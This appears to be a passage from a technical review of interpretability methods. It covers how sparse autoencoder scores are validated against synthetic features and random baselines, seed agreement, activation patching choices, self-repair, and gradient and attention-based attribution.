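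Researchers more often want to choose between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in the number of nested subsets used at each training step, with three seeds each. For every metric, he divided the variance into differences between variants, seeds and checkpoints. The choice of variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only 7 of 34 metrics, a share that pure noise reached in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations. Four of the seven were basic measures of reconstruction and the number of latents in use. The other three were sae-probes at k = 1, sae-probes at k = 5, and RAVEL disentanglement. This method underrates metrics that improve steadily during training, because it counts their improvement between checkpoints as noise.

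The best variant also depended on the metric. The average correlation between the metrics' rankings was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four similar ones.

### Testing scores against known features

Testing whether a score is valid requires SAEs whose true quality is known, but that quality can't be known for SAEs trained on a real language model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) therefore generate artificial activations from features they choose. They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE design that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model.

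The version in the audit has 16,384 features. About two-thirds form trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as "pig" implies "mammal". A few features are common and most are rare. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of L0. Each had 4,096 latents, enough for about the 4,096 commonest features. He measured their true quality in two ways:

- Direction match pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosines of the pairs.
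- Firing match measures how accurately each latent is active when its closest true feature is (an F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms).

Autointerp and RAVEL could not be included because artificial features have no meaning in words. Sparse probing did reasonably well. For single features that the SAEs had room to learn, its rank correlation with direction match was 0.70 at k = 1 and 0.49 at k = 16. The correlation was lower at k = 16 partly because accuracy was close to its maximum, above 99% for nearly every SAE, even though direction match ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

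The two ablation scores did worse:

| Correlation with direction match | 10 latents ablated | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, features the SAEs had room for | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAEs | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

SCR at 500 latents therefore tends to rank better SAEs lower. It also correlates negatively with firing match (−0.42). A simple dependence on L0 would not explain both results, because direction match tends to rise with L0 while firing match tends to fall. Such a dependence might explain TPP's correlations at 500 latents, which are 0.60 with direction match and −0.49 with firing match. TPP also tracks quality better on features that the SAEs had no room to learn, although a sound score should show no relation to quality on those features.

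Chanin then scored a perfect SAE, whose latents matched the true features and their activations exactly. It ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at 10 latents, even though the same score had a correlation of 0.65 among the trained ones. This is probably because a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the unwanted attribute. Zeroing ten therefore removes eight or nine unrelated features, and zeroing 500 removes hundreds. A poorer SAE spreads the attribute over more latents, so the same ablation removes fewer unrelated features.

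Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP at all. This weakens SAEBench's case for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. The evidence against SCR is less consistent at its standard setting than at 500 latents. At the standard setting, SCR's correlation with direction match was 0.90, 0.30 and −0.10 on three modified versions of the synthetic data, with five trained SAEs each.

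### Random baselines

An SAE score should also be much lower for an SAE that has learned little. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with one part held at or near its random starting values. With a frozen decoder, every latent has a random direction, and the encoder learns when to activate each latent. With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random projection of the input, and training changes only its threshold and its decoder direction. A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

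The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On autointerp, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that a good result on current scores does not show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs.

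No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on sparse probing and the soft-frozen one on RAVEL. In comparisons over three layers of two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 tests of explained variance, 21 of 30 tests of sparse probing and 20 of 30 tests of RAVEL. The gaps are still small, given that the baselines have random parts where the trained SAEs have learned ones. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, all the RAVEL scores were between 0.49 and 0.51.

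The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is a substantial match in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any random starting direction, but this does not rule out a match of 0.6 after training. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a match of 0.31. The stricter limit lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691, but sparse probing only from 0.659 to 0.637 and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681.

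Chanin's audit includes a sharper set of controls. He took one trained SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent was active at the right times but wrote another latent's direction. He also built an SAE with entirely random weights and the same L0:

| Score | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
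| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, top 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, top 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The fully random SAE scored lower on every metric, so training does affect the scores. But autointerp and sparse probing don't use the decoder, so the SAE with a frozen decoder unsurprisingly scored high on both, as its encoder was trained as usual. Random weights also score well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because among tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance. RAVEL and SCR detect a broken decoder. TPP probably does too, though its drop of 0.042 is not much larger than the standard deviation of the trained SAE's score, 0.029.

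Korznikov and colleagues found that even with five latents per concept, the best baseline was still only 3% to 8% below the trained SAE. This is their answer to a possible defence of SAEs, that groups of latents capture a concept together even if single latents don't. They add that researchers usually label and manipulate latents one at a time, which makes sense only if individual latents are meaningful.

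Their results on artificial data are harder to dispute. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at once and some far more common than others. Four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The TopK SAE recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9%, so the task was possible in that setting even though the other designs failed at it. On SynthSAEBench, with 20 latents active, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, a very different ranking from SAEBench's. TopK did not keep this advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where frozen versions of the TopK SAE also came close to the trained one.

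### Agreement between seeds

If SAEs find the features that a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

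By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP of Pythia 160M shared 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Comparing more SAEs increased the overlap only slowly. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still appeared in none of the others. Agreement fell as SAEs gained more latents or kept more of them active, and rose with longer training. The unshared latents were less interpretable on average, but many had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, although its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the model's features.

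A reply came from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears in another run, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Their results for different designs, each with 16,384 latents, show a trade-off:

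| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The design with the best seed agreement has the worst reconstruction, so seed agreement is not a complete measure of quality either. Gerasimov and colleagues partly avoided this trade-off by pooling latents from many runs and building a new SAE from the most stable ones.

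They also found that removing unstable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction far less than removing stable ones. Unstable latents are active less than half as often, so the team removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Many unstable latents respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. In artificial data where 20 features lay in a shared plane, SAEs found the plane but chose different directions within it, and a typical latent reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but the evidence that it does so in GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable latents of different SAEs occupy similar subspaces there, but each set takes up about 60% of the available dimensions by effective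 rank, and subspaces that large must overlap.

The gap between "30% shared" and "75% reappear" is partly due to different definitions, though the SAEs and models differed too. If every latent reappeared in exactly half of all runs, two SAEs would share 50% of their latents, but none would count as stable or unstable by Gerasimov and colleagues' definition. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three figures: the average cosine of each latent with its closest counterpart, the share of latents whose closest cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that meet Paulo and Belrose's stricter condition. Whether latents are paired one-to-one or matched to their closest counterparts seems to matter little, since the two earlier teams each tried both methods and got nearly the same matches.

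The number of active latents, k, affects stability much more. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256. It also found that six statistics from a single training run could predict which latents would be stable, with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone. A researcher with only one SAE can therefore roughly estimate which latents are stable.

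### What predicting a latent's activity establishes

The autointerp procedure works on any unit with an activation, including ordinary neurons, so it can compare whole architectures. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small five-layer models on children's stories. In their main model, each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations at each token, much like a TopK SAE built into the transformer. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from each model and then classified 20 new examples per neuron, half of them active:

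| Model | Autointerp | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse transformer | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same number of neurons | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same loss | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Guessing | 0.500 | |

The sparse model is more interpretable than the dense model with the same loss, but it has eight times as many neurons. The comparison at equal width suggests that sparsity accounts for most of the gain in interpretability. Some of that gain may come from the test. A neuron in the sparse model is active on about 0.1% of tokens on average, so a random passage will rarely resemble one that activates it. Neurons in a dense model are usually active much more often, which makes inactive examples harder to tell apart from active ones. The result also comes from small models trained on simple stories.

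The sparse model's neurons are known, so they can also be used to check the features an SAE finds. An SAE trained on one MLP's output reconstructed it with a normalised error of only 0.038, but the average cosine between a true neuron's output direction and the closest latent was 0.465. A transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from its input, reached an average cosine of 0.709. As with the artificial data, good reconstruction did not mean the SAE had found the right directions.

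A high autointerp score shows that a description helps predict when a latent is active, at least on passages like those in the test, but the description may still be imprecise. The test usually contains equal numbers of active and inactive passages, whereas most latents are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active in 10 of 1,000 ordinary passages, and the judge classifies 90% of each kind correctly, for a score of 0.90. The judge will correctly select 9 of the 10 active passages but also wrongly select 99 of the 990 inactive ones, so only about 8% of the passages it selects will activate the latent.

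The test can also miss systematic exceptions. If absorption keeps a "starts with S" latent off for a particular 5% of words starting with S, those words will not appear among its active examples and will seldom appear among the random ones. The description "words starting with S" will then score well even though it is wrong about every word in that 5%.

A high score also doesn't show that the latent reflects anything the transformer learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that their latents could still get high scores from a judge. But the share of stable latents fell sharply, so agreement between seeds revealed a problem that the descriptions did not.

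The score also does not measure how a latent affects the model's output. A judge sees only when the latent is active, which is why shuffling the decoder left autointerp at 0.790 while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A latent that is active on legal text may have no effect on how the model continues a contract. Testing for an effect requires changing the latent and measuring the output. The same kind of experiment can test whether SAE latents are better units than ordinary neurons for describing a model's algorithm.

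## Effects of intervening on single components

Activation patching is the main method for measuring how a single component affects a model's output. It sets the component's activation to the value it takes on another input.

### One patch, step by step

In the indirect-object task, the clean prompt could be the one in which John gives the apple and "Mary" is the right answer. The corrupted prompt is the counterfactual in which Mary gives it and the answer is "John". To test one attention head, a researcher would:

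1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record logit(Mary) − logit(John).
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one and let every later component recompute.
4. Compare the new logit difference with the one from step 2.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a common scale:

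share restored = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −3.5 on the corrupted one and −1.4 in the patched run, the head restores 2.1/7 = 30% of the behaviour. Testing all 144 heads in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per prompt pair.

The quantity in step 4 is the head's indirect effect:

indirect effect = output with the component changed and everything after it recomputed − output without the change

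Terminology varies. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls the full change in output from intervening on a component the total effect, and uses "indirect effect" only for the part that passes through later components. The rest is the direct effect, which is how much the output changes if every other component keeps its original value. A variant called path patching changes only what one chosen later component receives, which can show whether two heads interact directly.

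### Damaging a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

The steps above restore a corrupted run. A researcher can also damage a clean run by inserting a corrupted value, and the two experiments often find different components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why with a component C that drives the output and reads from A and B:

| What C needs | Damaging A or B alone | Restoring A or B alone |
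|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Breaks the behaviour | Has no effect |
| Either A or B | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |

A second example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, damaging one component at a time identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Restoring one component at a time identifies only the neuron, because the head's output is useless without "Peace". The neuron's saved value already contains the result of the earlier steps, so restoring it is enough. Damaging therefore tests whether a component is necessary when the rest of the model is intact, while restoring tests whether it is sufficient when the rest is corrupted.

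Both experiments detect only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" can reveal where the model identifies the person, but not where it determines that the answer should be a country.

### What to put in a component's place

Without a matched prompt, researchers can set the component to zero, to its average over many prompts, or to its value on a random prompt. Lawrence Chan and colleagues object that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could produce, according to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Zeroing can also remove a constant that the model depends on, such as the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

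Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, such as evidence for a different name, or a value that conflicts with the rest of the network. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they train a constant a* that keeps the altered model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

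a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the model with the component set to a and the full model

No replacement for a component's output that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant. The average loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from different constants, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best one.

The comparison covers attention heads and MLP layers in the indirect-object task. The third column gives the loss from the learned constant as a share of the loss from each method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches the ranking from counterfactual prompts.

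| Replacement | Depends on the current prompt? | Learned constant's loss as a share | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | No | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average | No | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Value on a random prompt | No | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Learned constant | No | 100% | 0.907 |
| Value on a matched counterfactual | Yes | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, zeroing does about nine times as much harm as replacing it with the learned constant, so by this definition most of the importance measured by zeroing is spoofing. But a learned constant can understate a component's importance. If every prompt in a dataset had the same answer, for example, the constant could supply that answer.

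Researchers can also corrupt a run by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of key words, such as the subject of a sentence. They then restore components to their original values one at a time. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced this method, known as causal tracing, in 2022 to find where GPT models process facts.

### How the method changes which components look important

The measured effect also depends on the choice of output score. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.2% to 1.5% but a probability of 27% to 73%. The same contribution from a head can therefore produce a change in probability 35 times larger, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference changes by 2 in both cases and is unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally. However, it can also rise because a patch damages the model and lowers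 the wrong answer's logit. KL divergence measures changes across the whole output distribution, including those unrelated to the task.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much these choices matter, using only the restoring direction. Wang and colleagues had already traced the indirect-object behaviour in GPT-2 small to several groups of heads. Duplicate Token heads detect the repeated name, and S-Inhibition heads use this to steer attention away from it. Name Movers then copy the other name to the output, while Negative Name Movers lower that name's logit. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts, either by changing it to "Mary" or by adding noise. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average:

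| Corruption | Output score | Name Movers (of 3) | S-Inhibition (of 4) | Duplicate Token (of 2) | Negative Name Movers (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed name | Probability | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Changed name | Logit difference | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The Negative Name Mover missing from the first row shows how measuring effects by probability can hide a component. After the name change, "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The head's measured effect was −0.022, short of the 0.027 drop needed for detection. The missing Name Movers have a different explanation, which is the choice of words to corrupt. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", almost every method found all three.

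The choice of corruption also affected the original evidence on factual recall. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL peaked clearly around layer 16. Replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", mostly removed the peak. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. The peak also depended on restoring several adjacent layers at once, which typically gave an effect at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects.

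Noise may exaggerate some effects because it disrupts the model in ways that ordinary text does not. On clean prompts, the Name Movers' attention to the right name averaged 0.58. With noise, their attention was split between the two names (0.26 and 0.21), whereas changing the name reversed which one received more. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads brought back all of the logit difference after a name change but only 49% after noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, changing the tokens produced sharper peaks than adding noise.

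### Redundancy and self-repair

Suppose two heads each produce a value of 1, and the output is the larger of the two. Removing either head alone leaves the output at 1, so each has an effect of 0. These single-component effects sum to 0, even though removing both heads lowers the output from 1 to 0.

GPT-2 small has a less extreme version of this. Its Backup Name Mover heads contribute more when the primary Name Movers stop working. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) removed groups of heads by replacing their activations with their averages. Removing the three primary heads lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing eight backup heads lowered it by 0.350. Removing both groups together lowered it by 1.869, more than twice the sum of the separate effects.

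McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the values of one attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's values on other prompts, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed. Compensation was strongest when they replaced middle layers, with later layers restoring about 70% of the lost logit. Some attention layers contributed more than before, while late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't be the only cause of compensation.

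Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many later heads in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

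Part of the effect comes from layer normalisation and not from another component taking over. Let S and S′ be the factors by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream before and after the ablation. If no later head or MLP responds, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head often shortens the stream, so S′ is smaller than S and normalisation makes everything else slightly larger. With an original logit of 15, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 and a lost direct effect of 0.5, the logit falls by only 0.21, because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. Zeroing a head that had been helping can even raise the correct logit, which is another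 reason to avoid zeros.

Because repair is usually incomplete, important heads tend to remain detectable. The greater risk is misranking borderline heads, since a small indirect effect can mean either that a head does little or that other heads can replace it.

### What single-site patching can't detect

Explanations of a circuit often reuse effects measured on single components, which assumes that a head's effect stays the same after another head changes. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one site at a time sometimes cannot test this assumption.

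Let a and b be the changes in the outputs of an earlier head A and a later head B, and suppose that patching A always changes B by the same amount, so b = a. Two possible mechanisms are:

output change = a + b

output change = a + b + a(b − a)

The extra term is zero when we patch A, because b then equals a, and when we patch B, because a stays at 0. The two mechanisms therefore give the same result in every single-site experiment. Their predictions differ if we set a to 1 and b to 3 at the same time, where the first predicts 4 and the second predicts 6.

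In general, which interactions can go undetected depends on how A affects B. If the connection is linear plus a constant, interactions of degree 2 and above can go undetected, as in this example. For the idealised normalisation in the analysis, undetected terms start at degree 5, and for softmax and gated connections no polynomial term can go undetected. For linear connections, the proportion left undetermined grows with the number of sites. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients, and single-site data determine only 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five sites, the data determine 16 out of 56, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

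Real connections aren't exactly linear, so Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each run used a pair of attention-layer outputs, each summarised by one number. In every run, single-site patching could detect any cubic interaction to some degree. They also estimated, from the activations alone, which cubic interaction it should detect least well. In 171 runs, the mean square of this interaction was more than ten times larger when they patched both sites than when they patched one. In 180 runs, the ratio between the two was higher than for 95% of randomly chosen interactions. This post hoc analysis estimates how detectable such an interaction would be and doesn't show that the models contain it.

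The comparison also requires both designs to cover the same range of activations. When single-site patches went beyond the clean and replacement values but joint patches didn't, 105 of the 185 runs seemed to contain something that joint patching detected less well than single-site patching. Matching the ranges reduced that number to 9.

Their proposed four-point test measures the interaction directly. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference with A set to u and B set to v:

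T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, clean)] − [Y(clean, v) − Y(clean, clean)]

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect when A is unchanged. T is zero if the two effects are equal. Single-site patching generally measures only the second.

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to S-Inhibition heads (A) and Name Movers (B) in GPT-2 small. Across 31 usable runs, the median root mean square of T was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. T could be much larger for single combinations, with a median worst case of 17.4%. In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, T stayed within both preset limits in all eight sentence templates. The planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those heads' values were too close to numerical error, so the researchers still call the result exploratory.

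S-Inhibition heads mainly change what Name Movers attend to, and the test excludes this effect by fixing the Name Mover's output, so the small T doesn't show that S-Inhibition heads barely affect Name Movers. The test can miss self-repair for the same reason. If a backup head raises its output when A fails and the model adds the two outputs, T is zero. But in the example where the output is the larger of two values, setting both heads to zero gives T = (0 − 1) − (1 − 1) = −1.

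### Patching as designed measurement

Erramilli proposes treating patching, gradients and group ablations as different ways to fill in one equation:

y = Ax + w

In the equation y = Ax + w, each row of A lists which components an experiment changes and by how much, x contains their unknown effects, y contains the measured responses, and w is the part of the responses that the summed effects don't predict. Patching components one at a time makes A the identity matrix. An experiment with the row (1, 0, 1) changes the first and third components together and measures x₁ + x₃ plus the corresponding entry of w.

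Intervening on groups of components can reduce the number of interventions needed when few components matter. In a small transformer, four of 32 candidate locations accounted for 98.4% of the sum of squared effects. The effects estimated from twelve group interventions had a correlation of 0.989 with those from patching all 32 locations separately. Large interventions make the response less linear, but dividing by a very small change magnifies measurement error.

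Under this framework, researchers test predictions on new interventions and add interactions only if the errors require them. On the indirect-object task, a model that added up the effects of each group of heads had an average error of 0.386 logits. Including an interaction between primary and backup Name Movers reduced the error only to 0.377. The backup effect is clear when both groups are removed completely, but the error is an average over many combinations that removed only some of the heads. An interaction between primary and Negative Name Movers reduced the error to 0.259. Negative Name Movers suppress the name that primary heads copy, so removing them helps much less once the primary heads are gone.

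A second test changed activations along eight directions in Qwen-2.5-7B and measured the model's tendency to refuse requests. Summing the directions' separate effects explained 98.3% of the variance, and including all 28 pairwise interactions gave no detectable improvement. The need for interactions depends on the coordinates, so this result doesn't show that the refusal mechanism itself is additive. In a transformer built to detect "A followed by B", addition worked if one coordinate already recorded the whole pattern, but it explained only about half of the variance when the two letters had separate coordinates.

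### Does a measured effect show where to edit?

In GPT-J, how well restoring a layer brought back a fact did little to predict how well editing that layer would change the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts. They used causal tracing to measure the effect of restoring each layer, then used an editing method called ROME to change one MLP layer so that the model preferred a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13).

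ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict. But this can't fully explain why tracing predicted edit success so poorly. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still explained at most another 3.2%. They suggest that tracing finds where a fact's information is present during a run, but that edits at many different layers can override that information. A successful edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored there.

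Later results are more mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing results with editing success across layers in two models that generate text by filling in masked words. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. This comparison tests whether tracing identifies good layers in general, which is easier than predicting the best layer for each fact. Predicting the layer for a single fact is also harder because the traced location can depend on the prompt's wording. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three different prompts gave layers 12, 16 and 20.

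*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) examined corrections to the behaviour of AI agents rather than to facts. It compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning restricted to layers that interventions had identified as important, using the same training data for both. The results varied across five model families. Two rules for predicting when restricted fine-tuning would work failed on families that were not used to form them. One of these rules was based on the depth of the layer with the largest effect.

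## Attribution scores

An attribution score assigns part of a model's output to an input token, component or connection without testing each one separately. Exact patching takes a separate forward pass for each component, which is impractical for the smallest parts of large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B for a single 1,024-token prompt. Most attribution scores use gradients, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every activation and takes about as much compute as two forward passes.

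### Gradients and saturation

Let M be an output score such as the logit difference, x_t the embedding of token t, and g_t the gradient of M with respect to that embedding. The simplest score is:

gradient times input = x_t · g_t

A common variant replaces x_t with x_t − x′_t, where x′_t is a baseline such as a zero vector or the vector for the matching token in a counterfactual prompt.

A gradient is the slope at a single point, so it can be a poor estimate of the effect of a large change. For example, if f(x) = min(x, 1) and x increases from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. Multiplying the change in x by the slope gives an estimate of 2 × 1 = 2 with the slope at the start, and 2 × 0 = 0 with the slope at the end, where the function is flat.

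Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IG_t = (x_t − x′_t) · average of g_t at x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In practice, researchers average the slope at m points along the path. Five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2) give a score of 0.8 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using 20 to 300 points.

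Integrated gradients is complete, meaning that the scores of all tokens add up to M(x) − M(x′). It also gives identical scores for any two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such uniqueness results depend on fixing the class of methods in advance.

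Shapley values, for example, fall outside that class. Computing them involves switching inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averaging each input's effect over all possible orders. For min(x₁, x₂), as the inputs go from (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole change in output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input throughout the path. Shapley values attribute half to each input, because the output rises only when the second of the two switches. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

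### Attention weights, rollout and direct logit attribution

Some attribution scores need only a forward pass. The simplest is the attention weight between two positions, but it doesn't account for the length of the value vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5.

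After the first layer, each position also holds a mixture of information from several tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace that mixture back to the input. It averages the attention matrix over heads, mixes it equally with the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

Ā_ℓ = 0.5 × (average attention in layer ℓ) + 0.5 × I

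rollout = Ā_L × … × Ā₂ × Ā₁

Rollout works poorly in models whose tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Suppose the second token always divides its attention equally between itself and the first. It then keeps 75% of its own mixture in each layer, so after 12 layers rollout attributes 1 − 0.75¹² = 97% of the second token's mixture to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias towards early tokens and recommend correcting for it. Rollout also ignores the MLPs and value vectors, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as describing propagation through attention, not changes in the hidden states.

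Direct logit attribution credits components instead of tokens. The final residual stream is a sum of vectors written by the components, so the logit difference splits into one part for each:

direct logit attribution of c = o_c · (u_Mary − u_John) ÷ S

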